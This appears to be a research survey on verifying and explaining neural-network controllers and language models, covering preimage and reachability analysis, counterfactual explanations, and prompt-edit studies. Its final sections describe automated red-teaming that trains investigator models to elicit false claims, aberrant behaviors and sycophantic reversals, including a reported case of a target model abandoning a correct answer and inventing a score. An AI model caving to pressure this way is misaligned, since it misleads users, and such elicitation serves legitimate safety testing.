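One polytope from the cart-pole run is fairly easy to read, since it consists of a range for each of the four inputs and one inequality on their weighted sum. Nobody could predict the aircraft's behavior by reading the Dubins answer, which has 677 polytopes. The controller chooses a rudder setting and a throttle setting from four options each, so each polytope needs six inequalities, and each inequality has a weight for each of the eight inputs. The full list has 4,062 inequalities with about 32,000 weights, and it covers three quarters of one behavior in a small region. The network itself has only about 70,000 parameters.

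Zhang and colleagues measure the number of polytopes, the coverage and the time, but not whether people understand the result. Stopping earlier gives a shorter list but leaves more of the behavior unexplained.

A list can be long even when the policy is simple, because its length also depends on the method used to compute it. The braking region is a single four-sided polygon, but input splitting describes 92% of it with three polygons. On the lunar lander, a better rule for choosing splits reduced the number of polytopes by up to 81% without changing the network. Merging neighboring polytopes might shorten some lists further.

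People don't have to read the list themselves, because a program can use it to check a proposed rule. For the rule "when the pole leans left, the controller pushes left", the program checks whether all states in which the pole leans left lie inside the inner approximation. If they do, the rule is true. If they don't, the rule may still be true, since the approximation leaves out part of the preimage, but the program can return the uncovered states for testing.

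The polytopes can also support a short claim that a person can read without examining the polytopes themselves. Zhang and colleagues considered the region of states in which a lunar lander is left of its landing pad, moving right and descending fast. PREMAP needed 120 polytopes and about seven minutes to support the claim that the controller fires the main engine in at least 90% of that region.

The 90% could be slightly off because PREMAP normally estimates volumes from samples, but every state in the polytopes still provably leads to the behavior. An earlier version of the tool, described in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), required an exact volume calculation before accepting such a claim. The later published algorithm accepts the estimate. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals to account for the sampling error,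 and with 2,000 samples most of these were less than one percentage point wide.

A percentage also doesn't show where the exceptions are, but a picture can help. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4 × 4 patch across a photograph of a speed-limit sign and mapped how often the patch's possible contents would leave the network's answer unchanged. The map highlighted an area near the digit 5, which distinguishes this sign from similar ones. The map was easy to read, but it was not a proof, because it used the true preimage's size as estimated by running the network on samples.

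The TinyBERT study made a proved region readable by listing the words inside it. In a review that says the writer "loved" every minute of a film, the proved replacements include "enjoyed" and "amazing". In another sentence, "ruthless" can replace "brutal" without changing the positive label. A reader can judge these replacements at a glance, which would be impossible with inequalities on 312 numbers. This works because every candidate word has known values for those numbers, though most points in the proved region correspond to no word.

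## Tracing behavior back over many steps

The preimages in the last section cover one decision at a time, but a behavior such as "ends in a collision" involves many decisions. Each action changes the state, and the policy then acts on the new state. To find which situations end in a collision, an investigator has to model how the environment changes in response to actions as well as what the policy does.

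Suppose the distance to the obstacle falls by a tenth of the car's speed in each time step, and braking lowers the speed by 1 for the next step. Under the braking policy, a car that starts at distance 7 and speed 9 brakes on and off and touches the obstacle at speed 1. A car that starts at distance 7 and speed 10, inside the dangerous triangle, drives on for three steps, begins to brake at distance 4, and hits the obstacle at speed 5.

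If braking lowered the speed by 2 per step, the second car would stop with 0.6 to spare. The policy is the same either way, so whether the car crashes depends on both the policy and its environment. A proof that the car never crashes is only as reliable as the model of the brakes. Albool and Shoukry, for example, also computed preimages for a controller of a simulated running robot, but their guarantees hold for a linear approximation of the robot's motion. They could only test, not prove, how well the results carry over to the simulator.

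### Forward and backward reachability

Let F(x) be the state that follows x after the policy acts and the environment responds. Forward reachability starts with a set of states and applies F repeatedly to find the set of states the system can be in after one step, two steps and so on. If none of the sets up to step k contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for k steps.

Backward reachability begins with a set of outcomes, such as all collisions. It computes the preimage of that set under F, then the preimage of the preimage, and so on. If none of these sets contains a starting state, the system is safe.

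With exact sets, the forward and backward methods give the same answer, because a path from a starting state to a collision either exists or doesn't. Mitchell (2007) proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that this also holds when outside disturbances affect the system, provided that safety has to hold under every possible disturbance. The methods can give different answers when the question is whether some choice of controls could keep the system safe, which only the backward method reliably answers. A trained policy has already fixed the controls, so in principle either method works.

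### How errors build up

In practice, tools can rarely compute the exact sets. Many enclose each set in a box, which usually includes some states outside the set. The next step starts from the whole box, so the next box is larger than it needs to be, and the excess can grow with every step, forward or backward.

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, compared two ways of tracing behavior backward for a controller with ten neurons. When they worked back one step at a time, the excess area of the final box was 24.5 times the area of the tightest possible box. When they imposed the constraints of all the steps together, the excess was 4.7 times that area. The combined calculation took no longer in this test, but it generally requires more computation.

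Errors can also grow much faster in one direction than in the other. Suppose a controller halves the system's distance from a target state in every step. Over ten steps, an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0001 going forward, but grows to about 102 going backward because it doubles at each step. Mitchell gives the example of an electronic circuit that other researchers had verified with forward analysis, where errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more in backward analysis. Good controllers often pull nearby states together like this, so a policy that works well may be especially hard to trace backward.

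### A robot that forward analysis could not clear

Backward analysis can still succeed where forward analysis fails. Rober and colleagues trained a network to steer a robot above or below an obstacle, depending on where the robot starts. They then chose a starting box that included starting positions of both kinds. Each box computed by the forward analysis had to contain both routes, so the boxes also covered the obstacle between the routes, and the analysis could not rule out a collision.

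The backward analysis started from the obstacle. The policy steers away from the obstacle, so few states lead into it, and the backward boxes stayed close to it. None of them touched the starting box, which proved that the robot was safe. This took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the failed forward analysis. Splitting the starting box could have made the forward analysis succeed, but Rober and colleagues point out that the split would have to follow the exact line where the network switches routes.

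In another version, the network chose a speed and a heading. This robot also passed the safety check, but the backward boxes stretched out on the far side of the obstacle. This suggested that a robot there might turn back and hit the obstacle, and simulations confirmed it.

The flaw came from how the researchers had represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π, and both ends of that range mean "right". The network had learned to output headings near 0 just above a certain line and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so between them it passes through π, which means "left", toward the obstacle. If the headings had run from −π to π, the flaw would have been on the side where the robot starts. Someone running a forward analysis from the starting box would have had no reason to check the far side, where the flaw was.

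### States that must reach an outcome and states that may

With disturbances such as wind, one state can have several possible successors. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore define two kinds of predecessor. If next(x) is the set of states that could follow x, then for an outcome Q:

must(Q) = {x : next(x) ⊆ Q}

may(Q) = {x : next(x) and Q have at least one state in common}

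States in the must set lead to Q under every disturbance, and states in the may set lead to Q under at least one.

Suppose a car is traveling at speed 5, so its distance to the obstacle falls by 0.5 per step, and a slope can change that decrease by up to 0.1 either way. Let Q be the stretch of road between distances 2 and 3. The must set runs from 2.6 to 3.4, and the may set from 2.4 to 3.6. From distance 2.5, the car ends up somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1, so it may or may not land in Q.

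If the stretch is a goal, only a start inside the must set guarantees success. If it is a sheet of ice, only a start outside the may set guarantees avoidance. The two guarantees also need opposite approximations:

| Guarantee | Set | Approximation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the goal | Must | Inner | Every starting state is inside |
| The car avoids the ice | May | Outer | Every starting state is outside |

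The interval from 2.5 to 3.5 gives neither guarantee. It is an outer approximation of the must set, so it contains 2.5, from which the car can miss the goal. It is also an inner approximation of the may set, so it leaves out 2.45, from which the car can slide onto the ice.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short paper from January 2026, outlined an early version of FaBRIC. It defined only the must set and used it for both goals and unsafe states. By that definition, a car at distance 2.5 would count as safe from the ice. The paper's proposed calculation would avoid this error because it let the solver choose the disturbance, so the computed box would contain the whole may set.

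### How FaBRIC works

FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification) checks whether a system controlled by a ReLU network reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps.

FaBRIC writes each step as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU can be written exactly in this form, because a variable that is either 0 or 1 can represent whether the neuron is on. FaBRIC encloses curved motion, which can't be written exactly, between bounds made of flat pieces, using a method from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025).

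The outer algorithm, DRiPy, finds a box that contains every state that may reach the target:

1. Start with the system's whole operating range.
2. Compute bounds on the motion over that range, and encode the network.
3. For each state variable, find the lowest and highest values from which some disturbance could lead to the target. Together these values form a box.
4. Replace the range with the box and repeat. The bounds are usually tighter over a smaller range, so the box shrinks. In the tests, DRiPy stopped when a round brought an improvement of less than 1%, or after ten rounds.

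To trace behavior back over several steps, DRiPy can either repeat the procedure, using each box as the next target, or encode the steps together. Encoding them together keeps the errors smaller.

The inner algorithms search inside the outer box for a large box whose states all must reach the target. There are three:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box toward its center.
- CRISP samples states in the outer box and keeps those that lead to the target. It then looks for the largest box that fits inside the shape these states span.
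- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the samples that failed. It is meant for irregular sets, such as ones with holes.

FaBRIC accepts a box as an inner answer to the inverse query only if a forward analysis proves that the whole box ends up inside the target. If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails, the search starts again inside that box.

FaBRIC combines forward and backward analysis by dividing the time period. It runs forward from the starting states for the first part and backward from the goal or the unsafe states for the rest. The system reaches the goal if the last forward set is contained in the inner must set. It stays safe if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last one doesn't overlap any outer may set.

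### Results on three systems

Akinwande and colleagues tested a simulated cart, car and aircraft, each with four to six state variables. They trained a small, a medium and a large controller for each, with 96 to 1,000 neurons.

They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, a tool based on Rober and colleagues' work. For inner sets, the baseline was the method from *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026), which grows a ball around a sampled state until it meets a state that misses the goal. The table shows the time and the volume of the result for the medium controllers after five backward steps. Smaller outer sets and larger inner sets are better.

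| System | Outer: HyBReach-MILP | Outer: DRiPy | Inner: BURNS | Inner: CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 5.2 s, 0.041 | 33 s, 0.00064 | 8.8 s, 0.00038 |
| Car | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 125 s, 42 | 1,524 s, none | 117 s, 0.034 |
| Aircraft | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 1,060 s, 125 | Failed | 5,724 s, 0.00067 |

The aircraft's operating range has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's outer set has 63% of that volume, so it rules out little, while DRiPy's has only 0.02%. HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time on the car and the aircraft, which loosened its bounds.

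BURNS found larger inner sets for the cart but none for the car or the aircraft. It samples the whole operating range, and even with 50 million samples it found too few aircraft states that lead to the goal. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented BURNS from its description, so the original code might do somewhat better. CRISP's inner set for the aircraft has a volume of only 0.00067, but a six-dimensional box with that volume has sides of about 0.3, compared with 1 for the goal. CRISP took more than an hour and a half to find this set, and SHARP took about five hours to find a smaller one.

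### Does one direction suffice?

Akinwande and colleagues also compared FaBRIC with forward analysis alone. One forward run can check both properties, while FaBRIC needs separate runs for reaching the goal and for avoiding unsafe states. These are the times for the medium controllers:

| System | FaBRIC's steps | Forward alone | FaBRIC: reach goal | FaBRIC: avoid unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
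| Cart | 15 forward, 5 backward | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Car | 47 forward, 3 backward | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Aircraft | 8 forward, 2 backward | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

For the car, using backward analysis for just the last three of 50 steps cut the total time by more than half, and it cut the time even more for the large controller. For the aircraft, FaBRIC was faster at checking avoidance but took nearly twice as long to check both properties. For the cart, the backward steps only added work.

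Forward analysis was sufficient here because it finished on all nine controllers, though it was not always the fastest method. The paper reports no run in which backward analysis covers the whole period, and FaBRIC used it for at most five steps. Akinwande and colleagues chose the divisions by hand and leave automating this choice to future work.

The tests also provide little evidence about the effect of disturbances. The aircraft test had none, and those in the car test were at most 0.0001 in one variable, so the must and may sets were almost the same. Larger disturbances would widen the gap between the sets and make both guarantees harder to prove.

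### Why backward analysis has lagged

Rober and colleagues give two reasons why networks are hard to run in reverse. A ReLU output of zero could have come from any input at or below zero, so undoing the ReLU can give an infinitely large set of possible inputs. A layer's weight matrix also often has no inverse, so many inputs can give the same output.

Rober et al. and Akinwande et al. start with a region of possible predecessor states and, without inverting the network, use bounds or constraints on its forward calculation to discard states that can't lead to the target. But the starting region may be the whole operating range, where bounds are loose. Akinwande et al. add that nonlinear motion makes the problem harder still, and that a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one because the backward problem contains the forward one. Computing inner sets also requires repeated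 forward checks.

Forward analysis can also borrow methods more directly from the provers that check a network in isolation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that mixed-integer encodings don't scale to large networks. Their newer, forward-only method replaces these encodings with the linear relaxation and branch-and-bound that the leading provers use. FaBRIC's backward algorithms still depend on mixed-integer programs, so they face the same limit on network size.

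## Finding the nearest input that changes a decision

Someone who has just seen the braking policy drive on at distance 6 and speed 9.9 may not need a map of every braking state. They may only want to know what would have made the car brake. The answer is a counterfactual, the closest input to a given one at which the policy does something else. For a starting input x and a behavior Q, it is the input x′ that minimizes

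dist(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being in Q.

A counterfactual is therefore one point in the preimage of Q, and the distance function determines which one. Finding it answers the same "Why didn't you …?" question as Hayes and Shah's robot system, but requires searching possible inputs instead of a log.

### The search as an optimization

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Their method keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input:

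min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs that differ from the desired output y′, and the second penalizes moving away from the starting input. In practice, a program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

For the braking policy, f is the score s and y′ is the threshold of 1. The score at d = 6 and v = 9.9 is 0.3. Suppose we measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in d and v. Lowering the speed by t raises the score by 3t, while shortening the gap by t raises it by only t, so the search changes only the speed. It then minimizes λ(0.7 − 3t)² + t, which gives t = 0.233 − 1/(18λ) when this is positive. With λ = 1, the speed falls by 0.178 and the score reaches 0.83. With λ = 10, the speed falls by 0.228 and the score reaches 0.98. As λ grows, the speed approaches 9.67, and the car brakes just below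 that speed.

Straight-line distance gives a slightly different nearest point on the boundary, d = 5.93 and v = 9.69, which is about 0.22 away.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. The sum favors answers that change few variables, which are easier to understand. But the scaling can determine which variable appears in the explanation. If obstacle distances varied more than three times as much as speeds, the smallest scaled change would be to move the obstacle from 6 to just under 5.3. "It would have braked at a lower speed" and "it would have braked for a closer obstacle" are both true, and the distance function, not the policy, determines which one is given.

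The search can also get stuck. The braking score is flat at zero wherever v ≤ d and v ≤ 9, so an optimizer that starts there has no slope to follow. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

### What one counterfactual reveals

The answer for the braking policy should worry an auditor, because the car would have braked if it had been going slower. The query exposed this fault only because it started inside the dangerous triangle. From distance 9 and speed 5, the nearest braking states are around distance 6.5 and speed 7.5, which seems sensible because the car is closer and faster there.

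The counterfactual also doesn't show how far the fault extends. It gives one point on an edge of the triangle, but not the direction of the edge or the speed at which the fault begins. If the search has found the true minimum, the result proves a small forward rule that the policy drives on in every state less than 0.22 away from the starting one. If the search may have stopped at a local minimum, the counterfactual is still valid but doesn't prove such a rule. *STACHE* (2025) reports both the nearest states where an agent's action changes and the region around the starting state where it stays the same.

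Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which gives an auditor evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but this doesn't show that race had no effect on their predictions, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

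### Close but impossible

The nearest input that changes a decision may be one that could never occur. Changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier give it a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. But the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they poorly explain how the classifier treats real ones.

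For a policy that acts over time, a state can also be realistic but unreachable from the current one. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from chess. A user asks in what position a certain move would be best, and a standard method returns a position that looks very similar to the current one. But no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other, so the user can't act on the answer.

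The braking policy has the same problem. Under the simple motion model from the last section, a car at distance 6 and speed 9.9 drives on, and one step later it is at distance 5.01 with the same speed, where it brakes. The nearest counterfactual, at distance 5.93 and speed 9.69, is less than a quarter as far from the starting state, but the car can't reach it because braking lowers its speed by a full unit.

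A user who wants to bring about a different decision needs a state they can reach from the current one, but an auditor only needs a state that could occur at some point. Another car could easily be traveling at 9.69 with an obstacle 5.93 away, so an auditing tool that ruled out every state this car couldn't reach could discard good evidence of the fault.

Gajcin and Dusparic broaden the definition of counterfactuals for reinforcement learning to cover more kinds of changes and results. The change could be in the state's features, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event, or the social expectations placed on it. The result could be a different action, plan or policy. For example, a taxi passenger confused by a detour might learn that the taxi is going to collect someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to drop off the current passenger.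 Gajcin and Dusparic also want measures of closeness to include the number of steps between states, and searches to favor paths that reliably reach the counterfactual when the environment is partly random.

Some of these counterfactuals describe a different policy rather than a different input, so they are not points of a preimage. "Had it followed a different goal" is one of them if training has built the taxi's goal into the network's weights. If the network instead receives its goal as an input, changing the goal is an ordinary change of input.

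### Drawing a counterfactual for a game-playing agent

An Atari game screen has thousands of pixels, and changing them freely mostly produces noise. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, search inside the agent's network instead, and then draw a picture of the result:

1. Run the agent on the current screen and record the 256 numbers in its second-to-last layer, which determine the probability of each action.
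2. Compress these into a code of 128 numbers. A separate network has learned this code so that nearby points correspond to realistic internal states.
3. Adjust the code to make the desired action more likely without moving far. If z₀ is the original code and p(z) is the probability of the desired action at code z, the search minimizes |z − z₀|² + log(1 − p(z)).
4. Convert the new code into action probabilities and pass them to an image generator, along with a summary of the current screen. Training has removed information about the agent's action from this summary, so the generator has to take it from the new probabilities.

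In the submarine game Seaquest, one generated image adds an enemy on the left, and the corresponding action is to turn around and fire. Another image contains two submarines, which never happens in the game. Even a realistic image doesn't quite prove that the agent would take the corresponding action, because the search finds an internal code and the generator then draws a screen to match it. Running the agent on the image wouldn't be enough to confirm the action, because the agent reads four frames at a time and the generator draws only one.

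Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how real screens from Space Invaders looked, on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the method 1.93.

In a second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal agent from a flawed one that couldn't see its own ship. The agents had similar scores, and watching them play did not reliably reveal the flaw. Half of the participants then saw generated counterfactuals, while the other half saw the most similar real screen, out of 25 million recorded steps, on which the agent had acted differently.

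| Explanation | Correct after video only | Correct after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Most similar real screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

With the generated images, 60% of participants also identified the specific flaw, while none had done so from the video. The ship never moved in the images for the flawed agent, which was a strong clue. The real screens were perfectly plausible, but they often differed from the original in so many ways that participants couldn't tell which difference mattered.

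The participants knew that one of the two agents was flawed, while an auditor usually has only one agent and doesn't know whether it is flawed. Olson and colleagues also used a different setting for the flawed agent's generator to make the changes in its images easier to see. This may have made the flaw easier to find than it would be in practice.

### Generating states or searching for them

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulated bike-sharing system. The policy moves bikes between five stations, and each state has 38 features. GANterfactual-RL trains a generator on recorded states. The three versions of RACCER search the simulator for action sequences that lead to a different decision. They look for short sequences that the policy is likely to follow and that reliably reach the same state.

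| Method | What it searches | Preparation | Time per answer | Features changed | Plausible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Nothing; it generates a state | 50,000 s | Under 1 ms | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | A tree of action sequences | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | Possible futures | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | Alternative pasts | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

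All four methods found a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 states tested. A counterfactual counted as plausible if it met three conditions, one of which was that no station held more bikes than its capacity. The RACCER methods' counterfactuals were always plausible because these methods only visit states that the simulator can produce. However, they need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

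Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average. A reader learns that the policy would act differently in the new state, but not which of the 12 changes are responsible. The comparison didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

### Changing the actions or the policy

Some methods called counterfactual change the actions rather than the input. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, start from a recorded sequence of actions and look for a similar sequence that earns more reward. They measure the difference between sequences by adding up the relative change in each action, which suits actions that can take any value, such as insulin doses. In one simulated hour of diabetes treatment, slightly different doses raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

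They train a new policy to produce these sequences. On a simulated moon lander, the new policy found an improvement for 81% of test sequences, compared with 61% when they reran the original policy. When they required the engines to stay off in certain states, the figure fell to 31%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) looks for the fewest action changes that would guarantee a chosen reward, even in the worst case allowed by an uncertain model of the environment.

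COUNTERPOL, a method by Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, changes the policy itself. It looks for the policy π that minimizes

|J(π) − R| + k·KL(π₀, π),

where J(π) is the policy's average reward, R is a target, and KL measures how much its action probabilities differ from those of the original policy π₀. For a moon lander that averaged a reward of 50, a target of 150 produced a steadier descent and a slower landing. A target of −50 made it land further from the pad.

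*BXRL* (2026) adapts this to a named behavior, such as reducing a driving policy's collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1. The difference between the old and new policies shows where the driving would have to change. But several policies can be equally close to the original, so different runs may give different explanations.

These methods help repair a policy, but they answer neither a forward nor an inverse query. In the braking example, reducing the weight of 4 in the score to 3.2 would make the car brake at distance 6 and speed 9.9. But this change creates a different policy, so the result doesn't tell us when the original one brakes.

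### Editing prompts to explain a language model

Prompts have no obvious measure of distance, and an edit of one word can change a prompt's meaning entirely. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore don't look for the smallest edit. Their system, CHIVE, looks for edits that change one feature of a prompt and measures whether a behavior becomes more or less common:

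1. Collect 30 responses from the model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behavior.
3. Have that model form hypotheses about the cause and test them with 5 to 15 edits, collecting new responses each time.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the final explanation.

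In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min). For randomNum(10, 2), it answered 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Further edits showed that names suggesting a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while neutral names did not. The edits give a tentative rule about a whole region of prompts, and each edit is a forward query that tests the rule.

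### Do interpretability tools help predict the effect of an edit?

A correct explanation should help someone predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to test three tools for interpreting a model's internal activations. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labeled features.

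A predictor model read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurs, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers had already tested every edit. They counted a claim as true if the behavior's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

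| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 3 of the 479 cases where the edit had changed the behavior.

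The autoencoder's output sometimes misled the predictor. Once, when the user hadn't named a Twitch channel, Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular behavior. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behavior stands out because it activates concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. In their own test, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

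They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. The models' predictions improved substantially, including on types of prompt not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behavior just as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own behavior.

Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so these predictions aren't useful in themselves. Karvonen and colleagues use them as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. They also filtered out claims if the cause was vague or they couldn't reproduce the effect, so the results cover behaviors that are relatively easy to explain.

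CHIVE investigates a behavior only if it appears in at least 30% of responses to some prompt. An auditor worried about a rare or hidden behavior may have no such prompt to edit and would first have to search for one.

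## Finding prompts that elicit a behavior from a language model

In elicitation, an inverse query, researchers search for prompts that produce a specified behavior, such as making up a name for the user.

The preimage tools for small controllers can't find the prompts that elicit a behavior, because they work on ranges of numbers and prompts are sequences of discrete words. There are also too many prompts to list, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. Finally, a behavior such as "encourages illegal activity" has no formula like the inequality s > 1 for braking, so a person or a program has to judge each response.

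### Inferring a prompt from a behavior

Most of those 10⁸⁰ strings are gibberish, so researchers look for a sample of prompts that are both natural and likely to produce the behavior. This amounts to inferring the prompt from the behavior with Bayes' rule:

p(x | Q) ∝ p(x) · p(Q | x)

The prior, p(x), is the probability that someone would write the prompt x. The second factor, p(Q | x), is the probability that the model's response to x shows the behavior Q. A judge, usually another language model, estimates this probability by scoring responses. The result, p(x | Q), is the probability that x was the prompt, given that the response showed Q.

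Suppose an innocent question has a prior probability of one in a million and leads to a certain false claim 1% of the time. An instruction to repeat the false claim has a prior probability of one in a billion but always works. Multiplying each prior by its success rate gives 10⁻⁸ for the question and 10⁻⁹ for the instruction, so given that the model made the claim, the question is ten times as probable as the instruction. A search that considered only the success rate would return the instruction, whose success shows only that the model can repeat text.

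The prompts that work form a tiny inner approximation of the preimage, which is the set of all prompts that elicit the behavior. This kind of search can't produce an outer approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every such prompt, because it never rules out the prompts it hasn't tried.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early version of the search. One language model writes test prompts, the target model responds, and a classifier identifies the harmful responses.

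### Training an investigator

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to write prompts that elicit a given behavior. Each "investigator" learns from many behaviors, so it can propose prompts for a new one without starting a new search. The main target model was Llama-3.1 8B.

They began with a simple kind of behavior, giving one exact response y:

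1. Run the target on a large set of existing prompts and record its responses. Then swap each pair and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for a desired response. Train it to prefer the prompts that make the target more likely to give that response.
3. Repeat step 2 with a reward for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would not have written, and combine the versions.

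Step 1 uses forward queries to prepare for inverse ones. Running the target on a prompt is easy, and the resulting pair can be read from prompt to output or from output to prompt.

Step 3 is there because, after step 2, some investigators mostly told the target to repeat the desired text. The reward for a prompt x in later rounds is

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where p is the target's probability of giving the response y, q is the probability that earlier investigators would write x, and λ controls the strength of the second term. Since log q is very negative for unfamiliar prompts, subtracting it favors new strategies over "repeat after me". Later investigators found subtler ones, such as opening with a table of facts that leads naturally into the desired text. In a test on web text, the combined investigators' prompts were much more varied than those from step 2 alone. They were less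 effective on average, but the best of several attempts was more effective.

For a behavior described in words, the method adds a stage in which one model writes a response that satisfies the description. A second model then searches for a prompt that produces this response. When Li and colleagues skipped this stage and trained the investigator directly on the judge's score, it did no better than after step 1.

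### What the investigators found

Li and colleagues tested false claims, taken from a collection of common misconceptions, and "aberrant" behaviors, taken from symptom descriptions in a psychiatric manual. The table shows how often the investigators succeeded with the best of 25 prompts.

| Behaviors | Number tested | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
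| Aberrant behaviors | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came from step 1. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure for false claims to 93%, although some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

One of the misconceptions was that red capes anger bulls. The investigator generated a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target's answer included the claim that the cape's color helps stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. A curious student could easily have written this question, which doesn't mention the misconception.

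### Conversations with several turns

Some behaviors appear only after several exchanges. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared three families of methods for finding them:

- Methods that use only prior knowledge write the test conversations without running the target.
- Offline methods learn from the target's responses to a fixed set of prompts, as in Li and colleagues' step 1.
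- Online methods try their own prompts on the target and learn from the results. Huang and colleagues' version, EMBER, uses reinforcement learning and can write more than one turn.

The test behaviors included abandoning a correct answer when the user objects and ignoring a preference the user stated earlier. The table shows average success rates for five target models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For EMBER, it uses the better of the one-turn and two-turn versions for each target.

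| Method | Use of the target in preparation | Abandons a correct answer | Ignores a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | None | 4% | 25% |
| Offline training | 140,000 conversations | 10% | 0% |
| EMBER (online) | A few thousand queries | 45% | 19% |

EMBER was far better at getting models to abandon correct answers. In one conversation, the target correctly answered that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open. It kept this answer when the investigator first objected, but when the investigator objected again and named Alexander Zverev as the winner, the target apologized and made up a score for Zverev's victory.

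The results for the second behavior give less support to online search. The benchmark's ready-made conversations did better than EMBER on the three smaller targets, and EMBER was ahead only on the two largest. There were only 20 test cases, so each case counts for five percentage points.

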